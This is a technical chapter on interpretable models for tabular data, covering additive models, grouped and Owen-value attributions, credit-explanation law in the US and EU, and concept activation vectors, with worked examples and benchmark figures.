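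The asthma column is easy to understand, and its curve showed exactly how the model used it, but the curve was misleading about what would happen to an asthmatic patient sent home. Being able to read the curve didn't correct the error, but it let people with medical knowledge notice it, because the curve contradicted what they knew. They might have missed a misleading curve that matched their expectations.

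Caruana and colleagues suggest setting the asthma curve to zero or redrawing it so that asthma raises risk. Zero is probably still too low, since it treats asthmatic patients like otherwise identical patients without asthma. Redrawing the curve requires a number that can't be estimated from the data, because so few asthmatic patients went without intensive care. Deleting the column and retraining could leave the same pattern in the curves for wheezing or chronic lung disease. If asthma stays in during training, its own curve can absorb much of the pattern, which an expert can then remove.

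### Accuracy compared with trees and foundation models

The pneumonia model was at least as accurate as less readable models, with an AUC of 0.858 compared with 0.849 for boosted trees and 0.846 for a random forest. Across many tables, though, EBMs do worse than the best alternatives.

The broadest comparison comes from *TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025), a public leaderboard launched with 51 datasets. It uses Elo ratings, as in chess. A lead of 400 points means an expected win on 91% of datasets, and a random forest with default settings has 1,000 points. At launch, the best EBM entry had 1,292 points and the best entry for LightGBM, a popular boosted-tree program, had 1,532. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the standings for late 2026, when the leaderboard had 99 entries. The last column of the table shows how much lower the best method's error was than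 each model's, averaged over the datasets.

| Model | Elo, all 51 datasets | Elo, classification (38) | Elo, regression (13) | Best method's error was lower by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 (foundation model) | 1,859 | 1,845 | 2,144 | 8% |
| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1,411 | 1,416 | 1,515 | 17% |
| CatBoost (boosted trees) | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 17% |
| EBM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 21% |
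| Linear model | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 34% |

By these ratings, an EBM should lose to LightGBM on about 71% of datasets and to TabPFN-3.5 on about 97%. The gap in error between EBMs and boosted trees is smaller than the win rates suggest. EBMs are weakest at regression (predicting a number rather than a category), but that rating comes from only 13 datasets and is uncertain by almost 200 points. Standard EBM software adds terms for pairs of columns by default, so a model limited to single columns might score lower.

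*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits the data, did best on the regression tasks.

On some tables the choice of model hardly changes the score. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports 0.8430 for an EBM, 0.8439 for CatBoost and 0.8440 for TabICL, a foundation model. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, and TabICL took 19 minutes on a graphics processor. The gap in accuracy is larger on other tables, such as Chang and colleagues' intensive-care data, where a random forest had an AUC of 86.0% and the EBM 83.4%.

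There is less evidence for models that must work in a new hospital or a later year. The *Beyond IID* leaderboard covers such cases, but none of the 41 methods that Cheng and colleagues list for it is an EBM. An analyst should therefore split the actual table to match how the model will be used, train an EBM and a stronger model on it, and measure how much less accurate the EBM is.

### Curves that cancel each other out

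Suppose a lender's table has two nearly identical income columns, one from tax returns and one from payslips, both measured relative to the average. One additive model learns the curve $x$ for each column, and another learns $3x$ for tax-return income and $-x$ for payslip income. For an applicant who is 2 units above average in both columns, the first model computes 2 + 2 and the second computes 6 − 2. Both predict 4, and their predictions are almost the same for every other applicant. Yet the second model's plot for payslip income shows the score falling as income rises. The plot accurately shows how the model uses that column, but it can't be interpreted without the plot for tax-return income.

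The general name for this problem is concurvity. Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023), in *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, define it as the existence of curves $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and a constant $c_0$, not all zero, that cancel out on every row:

$$c_0 + g_1(x_1) + \dots + g_d(x_d) = 0$$

Adding these curves to a model's own curves changes the plots but none of the predictions. In the income example, the cancelling curves are $2x$ and $-2x$.

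Columns can have this problem even when they are uncorrelated. If $x_1$ follows a bell curve around zero and $x_2$ is its absolute value, their correlation is zero, but a V-shaped curve for $x_1$ can give the same output as a straight line for $x_2$. When Siems and colleagues trained a GAM made of neural networks on such data, the outputs of its two curves had a correlation of 0.92. Analysts should therefore check correlations between the curves' outputs as well as between the columns.

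Siems and colleagues propose a penalty on these correlations. During training, the model minimizes its prediction error plus $\lambda R$, where

$$R = \frac{2}{d(d-1)} \sum_{i<j} \bigl|\operatorname{Corr}\bigl(f_i(X_i), f_j(X_j)\bigr)\bigr|$$

$R$ is the average absolute correlation between the outputs of two curves, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If the table contains only the two income columns, $R$ is nearly 1 both when the curves are $3x$ and $-x$ and when they are both $x$. The model can avoid the penalty by learning $2x$ for one column and a flat line for the other. The penalty therefore pushes the model to use only one of the columns, and which one it uses may be arbitrary. In tests with two identical columns, the model sometimes kept one and sometimes the other, without favoring either.

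On California house prices, Siems and colleagues trained 60 models with the penalty and 60 without, each from a different random start. Without the penalty, the curves for population and number of households largely cancelled out, whereas with it both were nearly flat. The penalty also made the importance of most correlated columns vary less from run to run, but it raised prediction error by about 10%. Some of the choices between columns were still arbitrary, since the importances of longitude and latitude each fell into two clusters depending on which column the model relied on more. A plot from a single run can hide this, so analysts should retrain the model several times before interpreting it.

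The penalty works only for models trained by gradient descent, which rules out the trees in an EBM. An EBM cycles through the columns, which splits an effect between duplicates. Suppose two columns are exact copies, and each step removes 1% of the error that they can still explain. The first column gets 1% of the effect, the second gets 1% of the remaining 99%, and so on, until they have 50.25% and 49.75%. The curves don't cancel, but each shows only about half of income's effect.

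### Equally accurate models that disagree

The training method can change how much a sensitive column appears to matter in an additive model. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds of GAM on the COMPAS dataset, which records whether 6,172 defendants in Florida reoffended. A variant of the EBM that always picks the most informative column next, instead of cycling through the columns, produced an almost flat curve for race, which suggests no racial bias in the data. A spline model showed a strong effect of race. The two models' AUCs were 74.5% and 74.3%, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs.

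We can't tell from accuracy which plot to believe. The flat curve may only mean that the model assigned the effect of race to correlated columns, so Chang and colleagues prefer to look for possible bias with models that spread weight across many columns, such as the ordinary EBM. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) urges caution in calling any additive model interpretable or suitable for safety-critical use.

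How much this matters depends on the purpose. A lender explaining a refusal only has to describe the model that made the decision, and can use its curves to do so. A researcher who wants to learn about defendants or patients needs to fit several kinds of GAM and trust only the patterns that appear in all of them.

### Constraining, pairing and dropping columns

A monotonic constraint forces a curve to move in only one direction, so higher savings, for example, never lower a credit score. The analyst can impose it after training by averaging neighbouring steps that are in the wrong order. If a curve gives four equally common savings ranges 0, 4, 3 and 6 points, the result is 0, 3.5, 3.5 and 6. The analyst can also impose the constraint during training by rejecting any tree that breaks it.

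Constraints make curves easier to defend to an applicant, but they can hide real patterns. A rule that risk must rise with blood pressure would erase the dips that revealed the doctors' treatment thresholds. A rule that asthma must never lower risk would have flattened the asthma curve before anyone saw the problem. Studying the unconstrained curves first is therefore safer. Correlated columns should also be constrained together. If only the first income curve must rise, the model can still use $3x$ for the first and $-x$ for the second. Requiring both to rise rules that out, but the model can still divide the effect between them in any proportion.

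Pair terms of the form $f_{ij}(x_i, x_j)$ let a GAM represent effects that depend on two columns, and software can display them as heat maps. Caruana and colleagues fitted the single-column curves first, then looked for pairs that explained the remaining errors. They kept 10 of the 1,035 possible pairs in the pneumonia data, which raised the AUC from 0.854 to 0.858. One of these terms combined age and cancer. It rose with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it was highest for the youngest.

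With pair terms in the model, the age curve no longer shows the whole effect of age, so a reader also has to check every heat map that includes age. Pair terms also create a new ambiguity, because part of the age curve can move into a heat map without changing any prediction.

Dropping a redundant column gives the clearest plots. With only one income column, the model has to learn $2x$, and the curve shows the full effect. But a column that looks redundant on average can matter for small groups. When Chang and colleagues removed race from an EBM that predicted income from census data, the error rose by only 0.15% overall but by 5.6% for the 311 people in the American Indian and Eskimo category. Removing sex raised the error by 5.8% for women and 1.5% for men. Analysts should compare errors group by group before dropping a column.

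Sometimes neither keeping nor dropping overlapping columns works well. Caruana and colleagues also built a model with 3,956 columns to predict which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. For one high-risk patient, the four largest contributions to the log-odds were 0.31 for the number of hospital stays ever, 0.30 for stays in the last 12 months, 0.28 for the last 6 months and 0.21 for the last 3 months. A stay last month counts towards all four columns, so no single curve shows its full effect. Keeping just one column would lose the difference between recent and older stays. A joint score of 1.11 for "previous hospital stays" avoids both problems. An analyst can add up the four contributions after training or build the group into the model, as a two-layer credit model does.

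## Grouping columns and giving credit to the group

An analyst can replace several overlapping scores with one joint score, such as the 1.11 for a patient's "previous hospital stays". Adding the scores works in that case because the model adds up its columns. For most other models, the analyst has to choose both the groups and a rule for scoring them. Either choice can change every group's credit, including that of groups whose columns stay the same.

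### Four ways to choose the groups

The most common approach is to group columns by meaning. In *groupShapley*, Jullum, Redelmeier and Aas (2021) explain a random forest that predicts car insurance claims. They group its columns into personal information, the driver's track record and the car. For one customer, a single mother of four who drives 27 miles to work, personal information raised the predicted risk more than the other groups did. Jullum and colleagues attribute this to her long drive and the two of her children who also drive. But that group has 13 columns, including gender, income, job and marital status, and a single score can't show which of them mattered.

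Columns can also be grouped by source. *Grouped Feature Importance and Combined Features Effect Plot* (Au, Herbinger and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of all the measurements from one medical device. Grouping these suits a hospital deciding whether the device is worth its cost. Grouping by source also suits engineered columns, because columns calculated from the same record belong in one group.

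A third approach is to group columns that are statistically dependent. Miroshnikov, Kotsiopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual information-based group explainers with coalition structure for machine learning model explanations*, cluster columns with a measure that also detects nonlinear relationships, such as the one between a column and its absolute value. If the groups are independent of each other, a group's score is the same under the interventional and conditional value functions. Knowing one group's values then reveals nothing about the others, so both functions fill in the missing groups in the same way.

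The last approach looks at how a model uses the columns. In *Beyond Importance Scores*, Ghorbani, Berenbaum and colleagues (2021) train many decision trees, with each split choosing from a random subset of columns, and count how often columns appear near each other on paths through the trees. Two columns that appear near the same other columns are nearly interchangeable to the model. In one test, the outcome depended on six of 20 independent columns, which formed three interchangeable pairs. The method found all three pairs, whereas grouping by correlation would have found none. However, the groups describe how this kind of forest uses the columns, and a different model trained on the same table may use them differently.

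Columns can also work together without being interchangeable. In the earlier example, a machine fails when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch can stand in for the other, but an explanation of the failure must include both.

### When the groupings disagree

Suppose a lender's table contains income, savings and the average house price in the applicant's neighbourhood, and all three are correlated. Grouping by correlation would combine them, while grouping by meaning would put income and savings under "finances" and the house price under "address". An auditor who wants to know whether the model penalises applicants for where they live needs the grouping by meaning, even though grouping by correlation would give more stable scores.

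Jullum and colleagues say that there is no gold standard for grouping columns and suggest explaining the same prediction with several groupings. It is sensible to start by grouping columns that can't be separated, such as exact copies, a total and its parts, or age and age groups. The analyst can then merge groups by meaning, stopping before a group mixes things that the reader needs to tell apart. If two of the final groups are still correlated, as finances and address are here, the analyst needs to compare value functions for them, just as for correlated columns.

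The analyst should also fix the groups before seeing any scores. Otherwise they can easily pick the grouping that gives the most convenient explanation, and an auditor can't detect this without rerunning the software with other groups.

### Adding up scores or treating the group as one player

The obvious way to score a group is to calculate a Shapley value for each column and add up the members' values. The alternative, which Jullum and colleagues call groupShapley, applies the Shapley formula to the groups themselves. The software reveals all of a group's columns at once, and the group's score is the amount it adds to the prediction, averaged over every order in which the groups can be revealed.

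Suppose a model predicts 1 if three conditions are all met and 0 otherwise, with one column for each condition. The baseline prediction is 0. The column added last raises the prediction from 0 to 1, and each column is last in a third of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The first two columns together get 2/3. Grouping those two into a single player leaves two players, and the model predicts 1 only with both, so each player gets 1/2.

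The gap follows from the way a value function breaks down into pieces, each of which appears only when a certain set of columns is present. Let $c$ be the size of a piece, $T$ the columns it needs, $G$ one of the groups that it draws on, and $k$ the number of such groups. The group's credit for the piece is

$$\text{adding up: } c\,\frac{|T \cap G|}{|T|} \qquad\qquad \text{one player: } \frac{c}{k}$$

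The two methods give the same result for an effect if it uses the same number of columns from each group involved. This includes effects within a single group and effects that join one column from one group with one column from another. Au and colleagues show that any difference must come from effects that use at least three columns from more than one group.

Such effects can come from the data as well as from the model. In the lender's table where savings appeared twice, income got 26.7 points under the conditional rule, and savings and its copy got a combined 13.3. If savings and its copy are treated as one player, income gets 25 and savings 15, the same as before the copy was added. Adding up the separate scores for savings and its copy would still give 13.3 instead of 15.

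Jullum and colleagues prove that the methods agree when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per group, and the groups are independent. For interventional values, the first condition is enough. In simulations with ten columns, they found that the gap between the methods in linear models grew with the correlation between groups, but stayed small when columns were strongly correlated only within their groups.

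For a model with curved effects between pairs of columns in different groups, they found a large gap even when all the columns were independent. The formulas above give an exact gap of zero, so the gap they found probably comes from how they estimated the scores.

Jullum and colleagues see no reason to prefer adding up column scores to scoring each group directly. Adding up takes longer and doesn't give proper Shapley values for the groups. Scoring one of 50 columns requires considering over 500 trillion sets of other columns, while scoring one of five groups requires considering 16 sets of other groups.

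One advantage of adding up column scores is that regrouping some columns doesn't change the scores of the others. In the three-condition example, the third column gets 1/3 however the analyst groups the first two. When each group is treated as a single player, merging the first two columns raises the third column's score from 1/3 to 1/2. If the third column were the applicant's sex, a lender who scored groups this way could make it look less important by splitting the other columns into more groups. Auditors should therefore ask for the full list of groups as well as the score they care about.

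### Owen values

An Owen value gives each column its own score, which is the average of what the column adds over only the orders that keep the members of each group together. The three-condition example has four such orders, because the pair can come before or after the third column, and either member can come first within the pair. The third column is last in two of these orders, and each member of the pair is last in one.

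| Method | Column 1 | Column 2 | Columns 1 and 2 together | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Shapley values, added up | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Group as one player | none | none | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Owen values | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The members' Owen values add up to the score that the group gets as one player, so an explanation can show both the group's total and a consistent breakdown by column. This is also why Owen values give the right total for one-hot columns. Owen values also take less computation than ordinary Shapley values. With 50 columns in five groups of ten, each column's score requires evaluating 8,192 sets of columns.

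Groups can also contain smaller groups. "Credit history" might contain "late payments" and "age of accounts", each with several columns. Miroshnikov and colleagues extend the method to nested groups by dividing each group's credit among its subgroups, and then among the columns. *Approximation of group explainers with coalition structure using Monte Carlo sampling* (2023) also covers the related Banzhaf-Owen value, which weights all sets of columns equally, but its scores need not add up to the prediction.

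Owen values give a sound total for a group of near-duplicate columns, but they don't solve the problem of dividing credit within the group. Under the interventional rule, the split still depends on which copy the model uses.

### Effects that cancel inside a group

Suppose an applicant's long credit history adds 5 points to the score and a recent missed payment subtracts 5. If the model simply adds these effects, a "credit history" group containing both features gets 0 under every method above. The applicant would conclude that credit history made no difference, when paying on time would have raised the score by 5 points.

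Printing the +5 and −5 under the group's 0 solves this, or the analyst can at least report the positive and negative contributions separately. An analyst who calculates only group scores will not see the cancellation, so any group whose score is unexpectedly close to zero is worth breaking down.

The group total is sometimes more reliable than the individual contributions, depending on whether the columns can vary separately. In the earlier model with two nearly identical income columns, which contributed +6 and −2, only the total of 4 is stable, because hardly anyone has a high income on a tax return and a low one on a payslip. By contrast, many people with a long credit history have never missed a payment, so the +5 and −5 describe two separate facts about the applicant.

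### How much accuracy depends on a group

Permutation importance extends easily to groups. Shuffling a group's columns together gives each row another row's values for the whole group, which preserves the correlations inside the group. The shuffle can still create impossible rows if the group is correlated with columns outside it.

Au and colleagues compare this with two methods that retrain the model, one without the group and one with only the group. They simulated 1,000 rows with three groups of ten columns. Group B was almost a copy of group A, and group C was unrelated to both. The outcome was twice the signal in A plus the signal in C. The first two columns of numbers show how much the error rose, and the last shows how much lower it was than the error from always predicting the average.

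| Group | Shuffling the group | Retraining without the group | Retraining with only the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.64 | −0.01 | 3.93 |
| B (near-copy of A) | 2.57 | 0.00 | 3.93 |
| C | 1.75 | 1.01 | 0.58 |

All three columns are correct, but they measure different things. The existing model relies on both A and B, so shuffling either one makes its predictions worse. A new model trained without one of them could get the same information from the other. Someone explaining the existing model therefore needs the shuffling results, while someone deciding which data to stop buying needs the retraining results, which show that A or B can be dropped but not both.

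Grouping doesn't remove every distortion. In another simulation, three groups had the same true influence on the outcome, but the correlation among columns differed from group to group. A random forest relied much more on the group with the highest internal correlation. The least correlated group's permutation-based importance score was, on average, less than half that group's score. The scores may accurately describe how the forest uses the groups, but they misrepresent the groups' equal influence on the outcome.

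Large groups also tend to score higher because they have more columns. Some researchers correct for this by dividing the score by the number of columns, but this can also mislead. Au and colleagues simulated a group of six columns, two of them relevant, and a group of two columns, one of them relevant. All three relevant columns were equally important. The larger group correctly scored about twice as high as the smaller one, but dividing by size would have reversed the ranking.

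### ExCIR and BlockCIR

Sengupta, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Correlation-Aware Feature Attribution Based Explainable AI*, propose a much faster score called ExCIR, with a group version called BlockCIR. ExCIR measures how consistently a column and the model's output move in the same direction. For each row $i$, let $\tilde x_{ij}$ be how far column $j$ is from its midpoint (the average of its upper and lower quartiles), and let $\tilde y_i$ be the same for the output. The score is

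$$\text{CIR}_j = \frac12\left(1 + \frac{\sum_i \tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i}{\sum_i |\tilde x_{ij}\,\tilde y_i|}\right)$$

A column's score is 1 if the column and the output are always on the same side of their midpoints, 0 if they are always on opposite sides, and around 0.5 if there is no consistent direction. To score a group, BlockCIR adds up the numerators of its columns' scores, adds up the denominators, and divides the first sum by the second.

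ExCIR measures a column's association with the model's output, not how the model uses the column. It needs only a table of inputs and outputs, and never runs the model on altered rows. For the earlier model that returns $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, where the two columns have a correlation of 0.9, ExCIR gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0.99. Sengupta and colleagues say that ExCIR explains "associations, not causes".

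BlockCIR has two further weaknesses. First, it is a weighted average of the members' scores, and the weights depend on the columns' units. Recording income in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies income's weight in the group by 1,000, unless the analyst standardises the columns first. Second, opposing effects can cancel out. If income rises and debt falls as the output rises, their joint score can be close to 0.5, as if neither mattered.

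Sengupta and colleagues tested ExCIR on 29 datasets of several kinds. In one comparison it took 0.17 seconds, against 24.9 for SHAP and 12.9 for LIME, and its ranking was similar to SHAP's. But when they kept only each method's top eight columns, ExCIR did worst of seven methods, with an average accuracy of 62% compared with 77% for permutation importance. On a dataset with known importances, its ranking had a correlation of only 0.29 with the correct one.

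A follow-up paper, *Explainability of Complex AI Models with Correlation Impact Ratio* (Sengupta, Khadka and colleagues, 2026), changes both definitions. BlockCIR now combines the group's columns into the weighted sum that correlates best with the output, and scores that sum. As printed, the new formula for ExCIR uses only the averages and spreads of the column and the output. Shuffling the outputs among the rows would leave the score unchanged, so the formula can't measure association or what the model computes.

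The follow-up tests BlockCIR on simulated data from 20 vehicle sensors. The ten highest single-column scores were all between 0.11 and 0.13, while the group scores ranged from 0.11 for speed to 0.43 for controls such as the brakes. The groups are easier to tell apart, but this doesn't show that their order is right. In a test on brain recordings, a model retrained on ExCIR's top six columns was 62.7% accurate, compared with 56.2% for SHAP's top six. This is evidence that ExCIR can find informative columns, but testing a retrained model can't show whether the scores were faithful to the original model. For now, both methods are better suited to quickly screening a large table than to explaining a decision.

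### A credit model built from groups

Groups can also be part of the model. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO released data on about 10,000 applications for home equity credit lines and challenged researchers to build an explainable model. The model had to predict from 23 columns whether a borrower would fall at least 90 days behind within two years.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *A Holistic Approach to Interpretability in Financial Lending*, describe an entry that won a recognition award from FICO. It sorts the columns into ten named groups called subscales, each with one to four columns. "Trade open time", for example, contains three columns about the age of the applicant's accounts. The first layer of the model gives each subscale its own prediction of the risk of default, and the second layer combines the ten predictions:

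$$r_k(x) = \sigma\Bigl(b_k + \sum_{p \in P_k} f_p(x_p)\Bigr) \qquad\qquad r(x) = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{k=1}^{10} \alpha_k\, r_k(x)\Bigr)$$

Here $P_k$ is the set of columns in subscale $k$, $f_p$ is a step function for column $p$, and $\sigma$ turns a score into a probability. The constants $b_k$ and $b$ are intercepts. The weights $\alpha_k$ can't be negative, so a higher risk on any subscale never lowers the overall risk.

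A subscale's output means something by itself, unlike a Shapley value for a group. For example, one applicant had a risk of 81.9% on the subscale for an external risk rating, which is the model's prediction from that rating alone. Looking up the rating on its curve shows where the 81.9% came from.

This structure did not reduce accuracy on the FICO data. The model's AUC was 0.806, compared with 0.805 for a version without subscales and 0.800 for the best boosted trees. But these data were unusually suitable. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018), which describes the original entry, notes that each of the 23 columns is interpretable on its own and that most algorithms perform about equally well on such data.

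To explain a prediction, Chen and colleagues multiply each subscale's risk by its weight, pick the two largest results, and then pick the two largest factors within each. For a sample applicant with a 95.2% risk of default, the top subscales were delinquency, with 1.973 points, and trade open time, with 1.947. The four factors were:

1. a rating of 6 or less for the worst delinquency on public record in the last 12 months
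2. no more than 95% of accounts free of delinquency
3. an average account age of 48 months or less
4. an average account age of 69 months or less

The last two conditions come from the same column, and anyone who meets the third also meets the fourth, so the applicant gets only three distinct reasons. Taking two factors from each of two subscales can also leave out a large factor in the third-ranked subscale.

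A less visible problem with the ranking of subscales is that it measures each one from zero instead of from the average applicant. Suppose one subscale has a weight of 2.5 and a risk of 60%, which is also the average for all applicants. Another has a weight of 1.5 and a risk of 80%, where the average is 40%. Multiplying weight by risk gives the first 1.5 points and the second 1.2, so the first ranks higher even though the applicant's risk on it is average. A lender can fix this by subtracting each subscale's average risk before multiplying, which gives the first 0 points and the second 0.6.

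### How specific US lenders have to be

US law limits how far a lender can simplify such an explanation. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a statement of reasons for refusing credit must be specific and give the principal reasons. The lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

Under the official commentary on the regulation, the reasons must relate to factors that the scoring system actually used, and the lender may not leave out a principal reason. The commentary adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. It accepts various ways of choosing the reasons, such as finding the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average for people who only just qualified, or furthest below the average for all applicants. Both methods are attributions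 with an explicit baseline, which the unadjusted ranking of subscales lacks.

The regulation doesn't forbid grouping, and its sample form includes "excessive obligations in relation to income", which combines at least two columns. But "personal information", the insurance group with 13 columns, would almost certainly be too vague, because it doesn't tell applicants what counted against them. A subscale name such as "trade open time" is borderline, and "average age of accounts too low" is safer. A lender can use groups to organise the analysis and then name the responsible columns in the letter.

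The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the regulator, said in a 2022 circular that a lender can't use the complexity of its algorithm as an excuse for not giving specific reasons. In a 2023 circular, it said that a lender can't just choose the closest reason on the sample form if that doesn't reflect the real one. For example, a lender that cuts a credit limit because of particular purchases generally has to say more than "purchasing history".

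In May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, so lenders should check the current status of both circulars before relying on them. The duty to give specific principal reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and its official commentary, which the withdrawal did not repeal.

### What the EU Court of Justice requires

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. In February 2025 the EU Court of Justice ruled on what someone in that position is entitled to know under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law.

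The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that telling people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result could be enough. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see.

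A group score such as "finances: −12" doesn't show which figure would have to change, or by how much. To find out, the analyst has to change specific columns and rerun the model, but can still use the groups to choose which columns to change together.

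## Defining a concept over several columns and testing whether a model uses it

Some models follow a rule that a list of column scores can't express. Suppose a model predicts 1 when two columns, $x_1$ and $x_2$, have opposite signs, and 0 when they have the same sign. The columns are independent and each is positive half the time, so the average prediction is 1/2. Revealing one column leaves the average prediction at 1/2, and revealing the other moves it to 0 or 1, so averaging over both orders gives each column half of that change.

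| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Prediction | Attribution for $x_1$ | Attribution for $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| −1 | 1 | 1 | +1/4 | +1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | −1/4 | −1/4 |

These Shapley values are correct, and the interventional and conditional rules agree on them because the columns are independent. But someone who sees +1/4 and +1/4 for the row (1, −1) would probably conclude that a positive $x_1$ and a negative $x_2$ each raise the prediction. A different model does work that way:

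$$g(x_1, x_2) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac14\,\text{sign}(x_1) - \tfrac14\,\text{sign}(x_2)$$

At (1, −1), this model makes the same prediction as the original and gets the same two attributions. At (−1, 1), it predicts 0 and the original predicts 1. The attributions at (1, −1) therefore can't distinguish the two models.

Grouping the columns gives the pair a joint attribution of +1/2, which removes the false impression of two separate effects. The joint attribution doesn't show which combinations of values matter, whereas a concept such as "opposite signs" does.

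### Three definitions of a concept

*Concept-Based Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pendyala and Choi, 2022) defines a concept as a true-or-false condition on the columns, such as "age is under 25" or "$x_1$ is positive and $x_2$ is negative". Software can check the condition on every row, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

TabCBM, a neural network that Zarlenga and colleagues published in 2023, learns its concepts during training. Karolczak and Stefanowski describe each concept as a weighted selection of columns.

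Karolczak and Stefanowski define a concept as a region set by limits on the values of a few columns. They call the concept a prototypical part when a model stores it as a pattern to compare new cases with. One of their examples is "luxury property", a home of at least 250 square metres, within 2 km of the centre and built in 2020 or later.

The opposite-signs rule shows how much each definition can express.

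| Definition | How it represents opposite signs | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false condition | ($x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 < 0$) or ($x_1 < 0$ and $x_2 > 0$) | Nothing, but somebody has to think of the condition |
| Weighted selection of columns | Weight on $x_1$ and $x_2$, none on other columns | The values, so all four combinations of signs look the same |
| Region with value limits | $x_1 > 0$ and $x_2 < 0$ | The other half of the rule, which needs a second region |

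Karolczak and Stefanowski also require the model to use the combination as a single unit when it classifies a case. People don't need a name for the combination. A model might, for example, predict financial risk from applicant IDs between 1,000 and 5,000 combined with times after noon. No loan officer has a word for that region, but finding it would show that the model relies on an accident of how the data were collected.

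### The case against single columns

Karolczak and Stefanowski base their case mainly on how people think. People take in a picture at a glance, but they have to read a row of 500 columns one value at a time, and working memory holds only about seven items. People also tend to classify a case by comparing it with a typical example, as doctors do when they remember how a disease usually presents. Readers given a list of column scores have to put together the typical example themselves, whereas "luxury property" combines three columns into one familiar item.

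The argument from memory supports shorter explanations, but not necessarily concepts, since grouping columns also shortens an explanation. The opposite-signs example is a better argument for including values in the definition of a concept.

Another of their examples is "socio-economic status", which they consider easier to grasp than age and zip code separately. But a zip code can be a proxy for race, and a combined score would hide the zip code's effect from an auditor.

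Karolczak and Stefanowski criticise TabCBM's definition because it identifies which columns matter but not whether high or low values do, and the table above supports this criticism. They are wrong that users of Pendyala and Choi's method have to pick examples with and without the concept by hand, since software sorts or generates the examples once somebody has written the condition. But they correctly object that the method can't discover concepts nobody expected, which matters most when a model has learned something strange.

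The position paper that proposes prototypical parts for tabular data offers no algorithm for finding them, but it explains why one is hard to build. The order of columns in a table means nothing, whereas neighbouring pixels in an image often belong to the same object. Tables also mix numbers with categories, and with many columns the distances between rows become too similar to show reliably which rows are alike.

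Testing such an algorithm would also be hard, because the field lacks tabular datasets with known concepts. Researchers therefore have to inspect the regions a network finds and judge whether they make sense. Karolczak and Stefanowski want synthetic tables with the correct regions built in. They also acknowledge that the benefits they expect for human thinking are still largely unproven in practice.

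### Concept activation vectors

Researchers can use a concept activation vector to test whether a neural network's output is sensitive to a concept they have chosen. Kim and colleagues developed the method for image models. It uses activations, the numbers that the network's hidden layers compute from the input columns to make a prediction.

1. Collect some rows that have the concept and some that don't.
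2. Run them all through the network and record their activations in one hidden layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector is the direction at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the rows that have the concept.
4. For each row to be explained, measure how fast the output changes when its activations move a tiny distance in that direction.
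5. Average the result over many rows, such as all the rows in one class.

If $a(x)$ is the row's activations, $h$ is the part of the network that turns them into an output, and $v_C$ is the concept's vector with length 1, the sensitivity in step 4 is

$$S_C(x) = \lim_{\varepsilon \to 0} \frac{h(a(x) + \varepsilon v_C) - h(a(x))}{\varepsilon} = \nabla h(a(x)) \cdot v_C$$

Suppose a layer has only two activations and the output is twice the first. A concept with the vector (0.6, 0.8) has a sensitivity of 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. A concept with the vector (0, 1) has a sensitivity of zero, even if the classifier in step 3 never makes a mistake. The layer encodes the second concept, but the output doesn't depend on it.

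The linear classifier can detect some concepts that are not linear in the input columns. No straight line through a plot of $x_1$ against $x_2$ separates rows where the two have opposite signs from rows where they have the same sign, but a network that has learned this rule may rearrange the rows in a later layer so that a flat boundary separates them.

### Tests on tables with known and unknown rules

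Pendyala and Choi tested the method on a million synthetic rows that follow the opposite-signs rule. They trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data that selects columns in several steps. Four of their six conditions were the possible sign combinations of $x_1$ and $x_2$, and the other two concerned irrelevant columns.

For class 1, the two opposite-sign combinations had positive scores and the two same-sign combinations had negative ones; the pattern was reversed for class 0. The classifiers for the irrelevant conditions did no better than guessing, so Pendyala and Choi discarded them. This is a small version of the benchmark that Karolczak and Stefanowski want, and the method passed. But the list of candidates already included the correct combinations. An analyst who had tested only "$x_1$ is positive" and "$x_2$ is positive" could have missed the rule.

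The second test used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. The five concepts were being under 25, being born in Mexico, being female, being born in India and having a doctorate. That order runs from the highest share of people with low incomes in the training data to the lowest, and the concept scores followed the same order.

Each of those concepts is a condition on a single column, so the census test doesn't show that the method works for combinations in real data. The matching order is also weak evidence about the model. People under 25 differ from others in education, marital status and working hours, and a classifier that separates the two groups can use any of those differences.

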